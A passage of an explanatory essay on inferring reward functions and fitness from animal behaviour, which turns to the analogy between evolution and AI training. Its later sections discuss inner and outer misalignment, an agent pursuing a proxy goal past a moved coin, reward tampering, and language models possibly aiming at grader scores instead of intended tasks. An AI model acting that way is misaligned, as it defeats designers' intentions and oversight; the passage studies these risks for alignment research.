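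This is strong evidence for the executors' side, at least in Sweden. The parents behaved as if they wanted successful children, which would have served their ancestors well when success and survival went together. But behavioural ecologists are still right that in conditions closer to those in which human drives evolved, the drives seem to roughly track fitness, and people adjust flexibly to local ways of gaining status, whether through land, livestock or hunting.

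### Did selection install rewards or behaviours?

Adaptation executors need not have rewards. Selection could have built the behaviour directly, and the beetles fit that explanation well, because a male that mounts anything large, brown and shiny may just have a reflex. To show that the bottle is a reward, someone would have to show that a beetle can learn a new behaviour to reach one.

The pleased faces newborns make at sweet tastes are weaker evidence of reward than they seem. In the 1970s, Jacob Steiner gave sweet liquids to infants born without most of the forebrain, and they made the same faces as healthy newborns. The brainstem can evidently produce the expression by itself, so a taste can trigger an inborn response without involving the learning system.

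The case for reward is much stronger for food and water in mammals, because the animals learn. Laboratory mice don't inherit a habit of choosing a particular bottle, so the mice that switched from sweetener to sugar had to learn which bottle made the gut signal rise. Tan and colleagues also created a new preference in mice by artificially activating the sugar-sensing brainstem neurons. When Buchanan and colleagues used light to stimulate the gut cells of mice that were drinking sweetener, the mice drank more of it. A fixed behaviour pattern would not transfer to an arbitrary bottle or flavour.

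Both mechanisms can exist in the same animal. Mice with a silenced sugar circuit kept their immediate attraction to sweetness but lost the ability to learn which sweet drink contained sugar. Selection could have built the attraction as a direct response, a reward, or a mix of both, and counting licks doesn't show which.

Human status-seeking is even harder to classify. Status could be a primary reward with inborn cues, such as other people's attentive faces, or a secondary reward that each child learns to value because high-ranking people get more food, help and company. Correlations between status and number of children don't show which it is, since either kind of reward would produce them.

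## Whether an objective can be recovered from drives

An animal's objective can mean the reward function that trains it, or the fitness that shaped this reward function over generations. For people, it can also mean what they would endorse after careful reflection. These objectives often conflict. Nicotine rewards a smoker who wants to quit, but quitting would serve both the smoker's fitness and considered wishes. A couple who use contraception and never regret it satisfy their sex drive and their considered wishes without serving their fitness.

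Bowling and colleagues draw a related distinction for artificial agents, calling a goal subjective if the agent holds it and objective if the agent's designer does. In evolution, selection would have to take the designer's place, but selection has no goals. So calling fitness an animal's objective can only mean that drives became common because they raised fitness.

An observer who wants to infer the fitness behind an animal's behaviour must first infer the reward from the behaviour, then the fitness from the reward.

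### From behaviour to reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem for optimal behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). One use they proposed was to discover what reward function a natural system is optimising.

A reward function fits the behaviour if it passes a test, which Oh derives in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For every state s and every action a,

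Σ P(s′ | s, observed action) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here P is the probability of arriving in state s′, and V(s′) is the value of s′ if the animal goes on behaving as observed. The animal's actions must lead, on average, to states worth at least as much as those its other options would have led to. A reward function that gives zero everywhere always meets this condition, because it makes every state worth the same.

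One choice reveals little about the rewards behind it. Suppose the child at the garden gate can take the path to the plum tree or go to the compost heap, and the discount factor is 0.9. Let P, T and C be the rewards at the path, the tree and the compost heap. From the gate, the path is worth 0.9P + 0.81T and the heap is worth 0.9C. If the child takes the path, the observer learns only that 0.9P + 0.81T ≥ 0.9C, which many combinations of P, T and C satisfy.

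| What the child wants | P | T | C | Worth of the path | Worth of the heap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plums | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| To be on the path | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| To avoid the heap | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.81 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mistakes help the observer. Suppose the child usually picks the better option but sometimes slips, and slips more often when the options are close. A standard model of this kind of choice is

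chance of taking the path = e^(βg) / (1 + e^(βg))

where g is the gap in worth between the two options and β measures how consistent the child is. With β at 1, a gap of 0.81 sends the child down the path 69 per cent of the time, and a child who wants nothing goes there half the time. The observer can now rule out the last row of the table. But the other three rows all have a gap of 0.81, so no number of visits to this garden will separate them. And if the observer doesn't know β, a careless child with strong wants looks the same as a careful child with weak ones.

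Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, showed exactly how much about the reward function remains unknown after unlimited observation. For an animal that chooses by the noisy rule above, with β known, its full policy in one environment determines the reward function except for two kinds of change. One is potential-based shaping, which is the only difference between the first three rows of the table. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action without changing the average.

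A perfect chooser reveals less, because the observer sees which actions are best but not by how much. Suppose that whenever several actions tie for best, the animal takes each of them some of the time. A new reward function R₂ then fits as well as the true one if and only if there is some function Ψ for which

mean of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is one of the best under the true reward function. Ψ serves as the new value function, and the new rewards for inferior actions can be as low as the observer likes.

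*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the reward functions that fit a closely related kind of noisy chooser. Leaving out the time index, it is

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) − γ × mean of ν(s′) + ν(s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the animal takes action a in state s. The observer can choose the values ν freely, apart from a zero at the end of life, and the formula will supply rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal. The paper narrows the choice with extra assumptions, one of which is that the reward function is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere. That would not help in the garden, since the first three reward functions each have a single entry that isn't zero.

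This limit is well established. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits it partly to econometricians, who published it in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to environments with continuous states and actions.

Watching the animal in other environments reduces the ambiguity. If a gardener moves the plum tree behind the compost heap, a child who wants plums will go past the heap, and the other two will keep to the path. If the gardener then replaces the heap with a plain lawn, a child who likes the path will still take it, but a child who was only avoiding the heap will no longer have a reason to prefer it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for inferring what people want from what they do, cites a 2022 proof that a reward function inferred from sufficiently varied environments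 can carry over to new ones, even if the observer still can't determine it completely.

A reward function inferred from behaviour in only one environment can fail badly in another. One squirrel might get a reward of 1.6 for burying a nut, whatever happens next. Another might get 2 if the nut is still there a moment later and 0 if a jay has snatched it, which happens one time in five. Burying brings both squirrels 1.6 on average, so they behave alike. If jays start snatching every nut, the first squirrel will keep burying and the second will learn to stop. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever a new environment responds differently to an action, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can imply any average reward for that action in the new environment. Their proof requires that rewards can depend on an action's outcome, as the second squirrel's do.

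### An unknown planner

These results assume that the observer knows how wants turn into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They divide whatever produces behaviour into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The observer knows the animal's entire policy π and looks for pairs (p, R) that could have produced it, meaning that p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner returns that policy when given that reward function. The proof is that a planner can return π whatever reward function it receives.

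All of these pairs send the child to the plum tree:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Picks the best option | Likes plums |
| Picks the worst option | Dislikes plums |
| Follows a fixed habit | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the largest immediate reward | Pays for whatever the child in fact does |

Observing the child in more environments doesn't separate these pairs. If the gardener moves the tree, a child who dislikes plums and always picks the worst option will follow the tree just as a child who likes plums and chooses well would. Someone who tries to help the child using only the child's behaviour as evidence can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

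Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the first pair has little or no advantage over the habit pair or the reversed pair, though most people would call it the simplest explanation. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy. The habit pair is close to that minimum because it is just the policy plus a zero. The reversed pair is only a couple of minus signs longer than the first pair.

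A sensible account of a human is probably long, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to give the size of each such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a sensible account is long, and their other results on simplicity hold only for programming languages without odd built-in shortcuts.

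People are fairly good at inferring what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake, and that nobody could learn these assumptions from behaviour alone.

The problem is less severe for animals, because biologists can look inside them. If a child learns to get more plums, plums are rewarding by definition, which rules out the reversed pair. Experiments can also separate habit from reward. When researchers silenced gut cells in mice, the animals' preference for sugar faded. No comparable definition or experiment exists for what a person would endorse on reflection.

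A milder form of the problem remains, and it follows from the optimal-reward argument. In a valley without jays, a squirrel that ignores the future but gets a bonus for burying nuts behaves exactly like a squirrel that plans for winter and has no bonus. Likewise, an ape with a taste for food behaves exactly like one that merely overestimates food's advantage. Where selection has fitted drives closely to an animal's weaknesses, the animal will behave much like a good planner that cares about fitness. An observer who assumes good planning will then infer an objective close to fitness and miss the drives. To find them, the observer has to look where the drives and good planning lead to different actions, as in a valley full of jays, where only the squirrel with the bonus still buries its nut.

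Evolution does little to supply the missing assumption about planners. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the idea that many human biases were the best use of limited brainpower in ancestral environments, which would show what kind of planner to expect. They doubt it, partly because they think it requires human goals to roughly match evolution's, "which is certainly not the case". The optimal-reward argument doesn't require this match, only that planners and drives together led to high fitness. But selection acts on behaviour, so two pairs of planner and drives that produce the same behaviour in every ancestral environment have the same fitness, apart from the energy their machinery uses. A history of selection therefore gives little reason to prefer one pair to the other.

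### Worms on a temperature gradient

Researchers have nevertheless inferred reward functions from real animals. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) studied the roundworm *C. elegans*. When placed on a surface that is warmer at one end, worms raised at 20°C with plenty of food move towards 20°C, while worms kept at 20°C without food move away from it.

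The researchers put 80 to 150 worms at a time on plates with different temperature ranges and tracked them for an hour. They described a worm's state by the temperature and how fast it was changing, because a worm can sense these but can't sense its position on the plate. They also had to assume a planner. In their model, a worm tends to keep drifting in its current direction and pays a cost for steering away from it:

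chance of moving to s′ ∝ (chance of drifting to s′) × e^v(s′)

They then searched for the values v that made the recorded movements most probable, with a penalty for values that differed sharply between similar states. They could calculate the reward from v.

For well-fed worms, the highest value was at a steady 20°C. Warming was attractive when a worm was too cold and cooling when it was too warm, so the worms steered by the rate of temperature change. They also tended to move along lines of constant temperature. Starved worms still tended to move along these lines, but they no longer steered by the rate of change, and the value was lower at 20°C than at nearby temperatures.

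Yamaguchi and colleagues checked the result in several ways. A model that included temperature and its rate of change predicted held-out movements better than one with temperature alone. Simulated worms that followed the inferred values gathered around 20°C, as the real ones had. The two patterns did not appear by chance in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data, and both appeared in another strain of worm. The strongest check used worms that lacked the AFD neurons, a pair that responds to changes in temperature. In these worms, the part of the inferred values that depended on the rate of change disappeared, as expected if the method had found something real.

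These checks support the model as a description of how worms steer, but they don't show that a reward signal trains the steering. A reflex that compares temperatures could produce the same movements. If a reward is involved, it is probably a secondary one, since the worms are attracted to 20°C only if they had food at that temperature. The method measures what the animal currently seeks, regardless of whether the attraction is inherited or learned.

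### Mice in a labyrinth

Mice switch between goals, so a single reward function describes them poorly. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, looked for several reward functions at once in recordings of ten water-restricted mice. The mice explored a dark labyrinth with 127 locations for seven hours. One location supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds.

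The method first uses a small neural network to estimate, from a mouse's route so far, which goal the mouse is pursuing at each moment. It then fits a separate reward function to the moves assigned to each goal, and repeats both steps about 140 times. It assumes that a mouse pursuing a goal chooses its moves by a noisy rule like the child's.

When the model used three reward functions, one led to the water, another led back to the entrance, and the third had no clear destination, so the researchers labelled it exploration. The switches between goals coincided with visits to the water and the entrance. On routes left out of its training data, the model gave the mice's actual moves a typical probability of about 52 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for an earlier method and 42 per cent for a single reward function.

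The use of three goals was partly a choice. The typical probability kept rising as the researchers added goals, reaching about 59 per cent with six. They settled on three because the labyrinth had two obvious attractions, further goals added less, and an earlier study had used three. The goals' names are also interpretations. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) used recordings from the same labyrinth and described two goals for the thirsty mice. It labelled the goal that led back to the entrance "tired", while Sheng and colleagues called it "home". Either label could fit, because a tired mouse and a mouse that feels safer near the entrance would take the same route.

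Good prediction doesn't guarantee the right reward function either. Sheng and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated agent whose two goals they knew. It predicted the agent's moves better than any rival method. But according to the paper's figures, the reward function it inferred for one of the goals was no closer to the truth than that of a simpler method that assumed only one goal. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025), which infers rewards from mice in a different way, relies on a weaker check, plotting the inferred rewards to see whether they look sensible.

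The experimenters had made the mice thirsty and knew where the water was in the labyrinth, so they could tell when a goal had been inferred correctly. To identify a drive that nobody suspected, they would have needed another experiment, such as giving the mice water and seeing whether one of the inferred goals faded.

### From reward to fitness

Suppose an observer has overcome all these problems and knows an animal's reward function exactly. Hungry-Thirsty, the simulated world in which an agent must drink before it can eat, shows how much this would reveal about fitness, because there the fitness function is known. The table sets the best reward function that Singh and colleagues found beside what each state adds to fitness:

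| | Reward | Added to fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 | 0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 | 0 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 | 1 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 | 1 |

An observer who took the rewards at face value would wrongly conclude that thirst is bad for a hungry agent and very good for one that has just eaten. The two conclusions are wrong for different reasons.

The thirst penalty of 0.04 has a purpose. It gets this learner to drink, and drinking allows it to eat. The gap between 1.0 and 0.5 probably has none. An agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst then returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. So just after a meal the agent is thirsty about one time in ten, whatever it does, and a meal brings an average reward of

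0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

If both states gave 0.55, each policy's expected total would stay the same. The gap therefore only moves reward between the outcomes of one action, which Skalse and colleagues showed can't be detected from behaviour. The gap could affect this agent only by making its rewards more or less erratic while it learns.

The observer could correctly guess here that the largest reward marks the source of fitness, since ending hunger raises the reward by at least 0.51, about 13 times the thirst penalty. The same rule of thumb fails in the foraging world, where the best reward function for a forgetful agent gave far more weight to novelty than to eating. The sign of a reward can also mislead. In the world of worms and fish, the best reward function for a long-lived agent penalised eating worms, although each worm added to fitness.

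A change in the learner can change the best reward function while the fitness function stays the same. When Sorg and colleagues let the foraging agent see the worm and plan eight steps ahead, it no longer needed a reward for novelty.

Different fitness functions can also lead to the same reward function. Take the squirrel that ignores the future and gets a bonus for burying its nut. Let W be the number of offspring it raises from a buried nut that survives the winter, and j the share of valleys where jays steal every nut. Eating the nut immediately gives one offspring, so selection favours the bonus whenever

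W(1 − j) > 1

An observer who discovers the bonus learns only that this inequality held. If the observer also knows that jays live in a fifth of the valleys, they can infer that W is more than 1.25. If jays live in half of them, W must be more than 2. An observer who wrongly believes that squirrels plan for winter can't explain the bonus.

### Treating a reward as evidence about its designer

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for inferring the purpose behind a reward function. It starts from the reward design problem as Singh and colleagues formulated it, but assumes that the designer, rather than the agent, is limited and may write the wrong reward.

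In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, because there is none where she expects the robot to work. A robot that takes her reward function literally may later drive straight through lava. The alternative is to treat the reward function as evidence of what Alice wanted in the environments she had in mind. They assume that

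P(stated reward | true aim) ∝ exp(β × mean true score in training)

where the true score measures how well the resulting behaviour serves Alice's aim, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work out which aims are likely. "Lava is harmless" and "lava is terrible" both predict her reward function equally well, since neither makes any difference on a map without lava. The robot therefore knows that it doesn't know about lava, and it can take the cautious route.

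In simulations, robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often than those that took their reward literally. The problem was harder when the reward depended on a classifier that identified terrain from sensor readings, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The researchers acknowledge that a cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

The same reasoning applies to a sweet tooth. Artificial sweetener corresponds to lava, because human ancestors never encountered it. The pleasure of tasting saccharin therefore isn't evidence that saccharin helps or harms fitness, although a literal reading of that pleasure would imply that it helps.

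To apply the whole method to selection, an observer would need counterparts for everything the method takes as given. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the method, lists three things as known: the stated reward, the rewards the designer could have chosen, and the agent's behaviour under each.

| What the method needs | For Alice's robot | For an animal |
|---|---|---|
| The stated reward | Alice's program | The animal's drives |
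| The training environments | Maps without lava | Ancestral environments |
| The available rewards | Any weights on the terrain types | Drives that mutations could have produced |
| A model of the agent | The robot's planner | How the animal's ancestors learned and planned |
| The designer's skill, β | How carefully Alice works | How closely selection approached the best drives |

Population genetics helps with the last row. In 2005 Guy Sella and Aaron Hirsh analysed a simple model in which mutations are rare and a population drifts between genotypes for a very long time. The share of time it spends with each genotype is proportional to that genotype's fitness raised to a power that grows with population size. This has the same form as the rule for Alice, with the logarithm of fitness as the score and population size in the role of β. Drives should therefore be better evidence about fitness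 in species with large populations, because chance has less influence there on which drives survive.

Inference is easier with selection than with Alice in one respect, because we already know from evolutionary theory that selection's general objective is inclusive fitness, whereas Alice's aim is unknown. We still don't know how much particular things contributed to fitness in the past. An observer who knows the learner and has a good idea of how fitness works can therefore use drives to learn about ancestral environments. For example, a strong built-in fear of snakes suggests that snakes once killed people who might otherwise have had children.

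### Functions and stories

Biologists inferred the functions of traits long before anyone formulated an optimal reward problem. In the seventeenth century, William Harvey used the valves in veins as evidence that blood in them flows only towards the heart. Similar inferences could also work for drives.

In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin argued that many of these inferences were just stories, and that when one adaptive story failed, biologists invented another. They compared some traits to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces formed where a dome rests on arches. Mosaics fill the spandrels so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the building around them. Traits can similarly be by-products of other traits, or the result of chance or ancestry.

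In Hungry-Thirsty, the bonus for being thirsty after a meal is a spandrel of this kind. Someone who believed that every feature of the reward function must have a purpose could easily invent a plausible but wrong explanation, for example that thirst is the sign of a large meal.

Ernst Mayr replied in 1983 that trying another hypothesis when one fails is normal in science, and that asking what a trait is for had led to many discoveries. The objection is strong against stories that nobody tests, but many can be tested. Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues tested one about black-headed gulls, which carry broken eggshells away from their nests soon after a chick hatches. They suspected that the white inside of the shell attracts predators. When they laid out camouflaged eggs, predators took 42 per cent of those with a broken shell 15 centimetres away and 21 per cent of those with the shell two metres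 away. Kittiwakes, gulls that nest on cliffs few predators can reach, leave the shells where they are.

The search by Singh and colleagues was in effect the same kind of test for the thirst penalty, because raising or lowering the penalty reduced fitness. Nobody can vary a human drive in this way and count grandchildren, so biologists have to rely on natural variation and comparisons between species. Some ideas about function are still only hypotheses. For example, Yamaguchi and colleagues hypothesize that worms move along lines of constant temperature to look for food elsewhere.

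Comparing species' drives to infer an objective resembles a method for robots in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018). A designer writes a separate reward function for each environment, and the program infers the single aim that best explains them all. The method assumes that each reward function depends only on the aim and its own environment. Related species break this assumption, since two cat species that ignore sugar may have inherited the same broken gene. Separate losses of the sweet receptor in several meat-eating mammals are better evidence, because different mutations caused them.

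Tests like Tinbergen's recover one contribution to fitness at a time. They don't show that all the contributions serve a single quantity, and biologists didn't discover that quantity by studying drives. Darwin reached natural selection by reasoning about variation, inheritance and the struggle to survive. He wrote that sterile worker insects at first seemed to him fatal to his theory, and Hamilton's mathematics of inclusive fitness came more than a century after Darwin first worked it out. Relatedness explains a worker bee's drive to feed her mother's young, but the drive is a poor clue to inclusive fitness for an observer who doesn't already know about relatedness.

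### What people would endorse

An observer who has a good model of how an animal learns and sees it behave in varied environments can infer much of its reward function. If the observer also knows about inheritance and ancestral environments, they can work out what many drives contributed to fitness. Neither inference shows what a person would endorse on reflection. An observer who assumes that smokers are rational will conclude that they want cigarettes, and one who assumes that they are irrational has to get a standard of rationality from something other than their behaviour.

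One proposed standard is reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this and similar proposals underdefined, and they cite evidence that reflection doesn't always lead to a stable answer. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people a puzzle about choosing between gambles and found that they disagreed about which answer was rational. When the researchers argued for one of the answers, some people changed their minds. The order of survey questions can also affect how people describe their own values.

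## What the argument changes in the debate about AI and evolution

Writers on AI risk often treat human evolution as a precedent. Selection for descendants produced people who want sweet food, sex and status, and who often limit how many children they have. If training an AI works like selection, an AI that learned to score well on some objective may end up wanting something else. ("Wanting" here means only that the AI's choices shift in whatever way brings the thing about.)

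### The comparison at its strongest

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the comparison its standard form in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They consider a training process that searches for a program to do well on some objective. The search may find a program that itself pursues a goal, as a planner does. Since the search keeps any program that scores well, that goal can be anything that leads to high scores during training. Their real-life example of such a search is natural selection, with humans as the goal-pursuing programs it found.

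Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the same comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and stress how hard the outcome would have been to predict. An observer who knew that early humans needed energy might have guessed that their descendants would like rich food, but not that they would pay for sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an advanced AI's wants to be just as loosely and unpredictably related to its training.

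The argument requires only that training score behaviour without distinguishing between goals that lead to the same behaviour, so training can differ from evolution in other details. Proofs by Skalse and colleagues support this step by showing that reward functions that fit behaviour equally well in one environment can diverge in another.

### Two gaps

The comparison skips a step, however. Selection changed the reward functions that people inherited, and each person then learned from rewards such as sweetness, not from fitness itself. A person's wants can therefore depart from fitness in two places. The reward function can differ from fitness, which we can call the fitness–reward gap, and what the person learns to want can differ from the reward function, which we can call the reward–desire gap.

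| Example | What brings reward | What the learner wants | Which gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet drinks | Sweetness | Sweet drinks | Fitness–reward |
| Contraception | Sex, with or without a birth | Sex without pregnancy | Fitness–reward |
| Refusing an addictive drug | The drug | To stay off the drug | Reward–desire |
| A game-playing agent | Reaching a coin | To run to the right | Reward–desire |

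People who like diet drinks want a taste that is rewarding in itself, so their desires fit their reward function well. Contraception is less simple, because a couple may put off having children for their careers, and people learn to want careers. But careers also bring status and comfort, which may be rewarding in themselves. So the couple's desires can match their reward function closely even though neither the desires nor the reward function matches fitness.

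*Reward Function Design* gives the example of a highly addictive drug, which many people refuse because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would be very rewarding. Some people who are already addicted to opioids take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect, and so in a sense edit their own reward function. The example isn't perfect, because someone who refuses the drug to avoid withdrawal and losing their job may simply be predicting future rewards correctly. A person who would refuse even a safe, lifelong supply would be a clearer case.

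The last row describes an experiment that Lauro Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

In AI, the designer's intention corresponds to fitness. Byrnes uses "outer misalignment" for a reward function that rewards something the designer didn't want, and "inner misalignment" for a learner whose values differ from its reward function. The familiar examples from human evolution, sweeteners and contraception, mostly illustrate outer misalignment, but people usually cite them as evidence for inner misalignment, that an AI trained on an objective may end up with different goals.

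The gap between fitness and reward also had causes that can be absent from AI training. An animal has too few offspring, too late in life, to learn much from its reproductive success, whereas a program can grade each of an AI's answers within seconds. The simulated agents of Abrantes and colleagues did learn from a fitness reward, but we can't tell from their behaviour in the world where they trained what they would have pursued elsewhere.

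In another respect, the optimal-reward argument makes the precedent more worrying. A limited learner can do best with a reward function that differs from fitness, so the animals' proxies weren't simply mistakes that a better search would have avoided. Designers face a similar problem when nobody can score what they want, such as advice that a user would still endorse ten years later, and they have to reward something easier to measure.

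### Was fitness ever a target?

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, objected to the comparison in a 2023 essay, *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. He argued that selection favours traits, such as a liking for sweetness, and that fitness measures how strongly it favours them in a particular environment. On this view, people never strayed from selection's target. They still have most of the drives it favoured, which Sotala takes as a sign that such traits can survive large changes in the environment.

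*The Evolution Argument Sucks* raises the related objection that evolution is not a person and has no goals. It also suggests a fix, treating fitness as the counterpart of a loss function, the score that a training process is designed to reduce. This is enough for the comparison because fitness can rank lifetimes by success, as it does in simulations, without anyone intending the result.

Sotala's point about lasting traits is harder to dismiss, but it is only partly reassuring, because a trait can persist after it stops being useful, as the jewel beetles' drive did when beer bottles arrived.

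### Which part of AI development corresponds to evolution?

In 2021, Byrnes set out his view of the comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities.) He begins with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. An inner algorithm chooses moves based on what is on the screen, and an outer algorithm edits the inner one to improve its play. In human history, the brain runs the inner algorithm and natural selection is the outer one.

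Byrnes doubts that engineers will reach AGI by using an automatic search to invent a brain-like learner. Such a search would need a long training run to test each small change. He expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves and then train it. In his version of the comparison, evolution corresponds to the programmers' work, and AI training corresponds to a person's learning within one lifetime.

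This matches the order of events in the optimal reward problem. It also turns the sweet tooth into a lesson for programmers, whose reward functions may have unforeseen effects in a world they didn't plan for, as with Alice's robot and the lava.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly grow much faster than its developers' control over it. Supporters point out that human abilities grew enormously within a few thousand years, a tiny fraction of evolutionary time, and expect something inside an AI to outpace its training in the same way.

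Pope argues that human capabilities grew suddenly because culture let people pass on what they learned, so knowledge began to accumulate. Before that, a brain went through an enormous number of learning steps in a lifetime, but nearly all of that learning disappeared when the animal died, and the genome changed only slightly from one generation to the next. AI training has no such loss to eliminate, because each step changes the network directly and the next step builds on it.

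Pope also rejects the usual account of why people love ice cream, which treats a modern person as a Stone Age person moved to a new environment. He argues that a modern person is a new learner with an old reward function, who learned to want ice cream because eating it was rewarding. The equivalent in AI would be to train a new agent in an environment where its reward function rewards something bad, and the obvious remedy is to avoid such training. Pope is right that the learner is new, but the old reward function did move into a new environment, and designers who reuse a reward function take the same risk.

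Two replies defended some use of evolution as evidence. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that explaining one event in human history doesn't justify never citing evolution. He argued that this standard would rule out most arguments from precedent, since the mechanism is never exactly the same. Jan Kulveit disputed Pope's biology in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*. Many animals learn from one another, so culture didn't begin with humans, and its existence can't by itself explain why only human abilities grew so rapidly.

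Both replies are mainly about how fast abilities might grow. On what an AI will want, the most defensible conclusion from the comparison is that a process can select minds by a score without producing minds that care about the score, since this happened with humans. The comparison doesn't tell us how likely this result is when the learner, unlike humans, receives the score itself as its reward.

### Reward as a cause of desires

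Turner argued in 2022 that we shouldn't expect a learner to want its reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer rewarded for eating pizza would give up the pizza to get the reward signal alone.

Turner's argument concerns *policy-gradient* methods, which make an action more likely when reward follows it. Reward changes the network by strengthening whatever computations led to the action, and those may have been about pizza, for example, rather than reward. Turner calls this "chiseling" cognition into the network. An agent that has never tampered with its own reward signal has never been rewarded for doing so, so nothing has strengthened a tendency to tamper.

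On this view, it is normal for an agent to desire something other than reward, and this can be harmless. A designer who wants a robot to care about pizza should be glad if it doesn't care about reward. The designer has to work out which desires a given series of rewards will produce.

*When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports the writer gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do aim at reward. The clearest cases are agents that compare possible plans by predicted reward, as the forager that kept returning to an empty corridor did. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts Turner's two main claims but narrows them. It argues that the people who develop these methods are looking for high reward even if the agents aren't. Researchers tend to stop using methods that get little reward, which makes AI research itself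 a kind of outer search.

### Outer search, inner learning or both

These disagreements depend on which human process AI training resembles. If it resembles learning within one lifetime, the relevant precedent is how people's rewards shape their desires. That precedent is mixed, since people want food and company but many refuse drugs that would be rewarding. If training resembles the evolution of brains, a trained network may contain a learner with its own drives, and the example of the sweet tooth becomes relevant again.

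Training today's language models resembles both an animal's learning and natural selection. Developers first train a network to predict text and then use reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing code. Each reinforcement learning update depends on the reward for particular attempts, as when an animal learns. But the trained model can also learn during a task without changes to its network. It reads files, runs tests and changes its approach based on the results. Training shapes how the model does this, much as selection shaped how animals learn.

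To the extent that training acts as an outer search, the optimal-reward argument suggests that it will install proxies where a model can't work out during a task what will earn a high score. Where the model can work this out, aiming directly at the score will do at least as well as pursuing a proxy. Samuelson and Swinkels reach a parallel conclusion about a fully informed agent and its descendants. Early humans couldn't aim for inclusive fitness because they had no concept of it, but a language model has read about graders and rewards before its reinforcement learning begins, so it could aim for the score.

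### Equations from population genetics

Several groups now use the mathematics of natural selection to describe how models change during training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a version of the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970. If offspring resemble their parents exactly, the equation is

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

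where z is an individual's trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies.

In training, the individuals are a model's possible answers. Suppose that half of 100 answers are correct, and that 30 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones have a boastful tone. If an update doubles the weight of correct answers, the boastful share rises from 40 per cent to (2 × 30 + 10) / (2 × 50 + 50), or about 47 per cent, even though boasting was not rewarded. This is one way training can produce a trait that its reward function does not include. Soubki and colleagues call it "trait hitchhiking", and in language models they found that the equation's estimates closely followed the measured changes.

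*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related equation to predict which behaviours will spread. Its training method, GRPO, has the model answer a question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose a behaviour appears in a share π of the answers and earns g more than the alternative. It then beats the average by g(1 − π), while the alternative falls short by gπ. Each also affects the update in proportion to how often it appears, so with each batch of answers

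change in ln[π / (1 − π)] ≈ 2κηg × π(1 − π)

where κη is a constant for the training recipe. The researchers estimated this constant from one run and compared predictions with results across 318 runs. They predicted behaviour more accurately by combining its frequency before reinforcement learning with its advantage under the reward function than by using the frequency alone.

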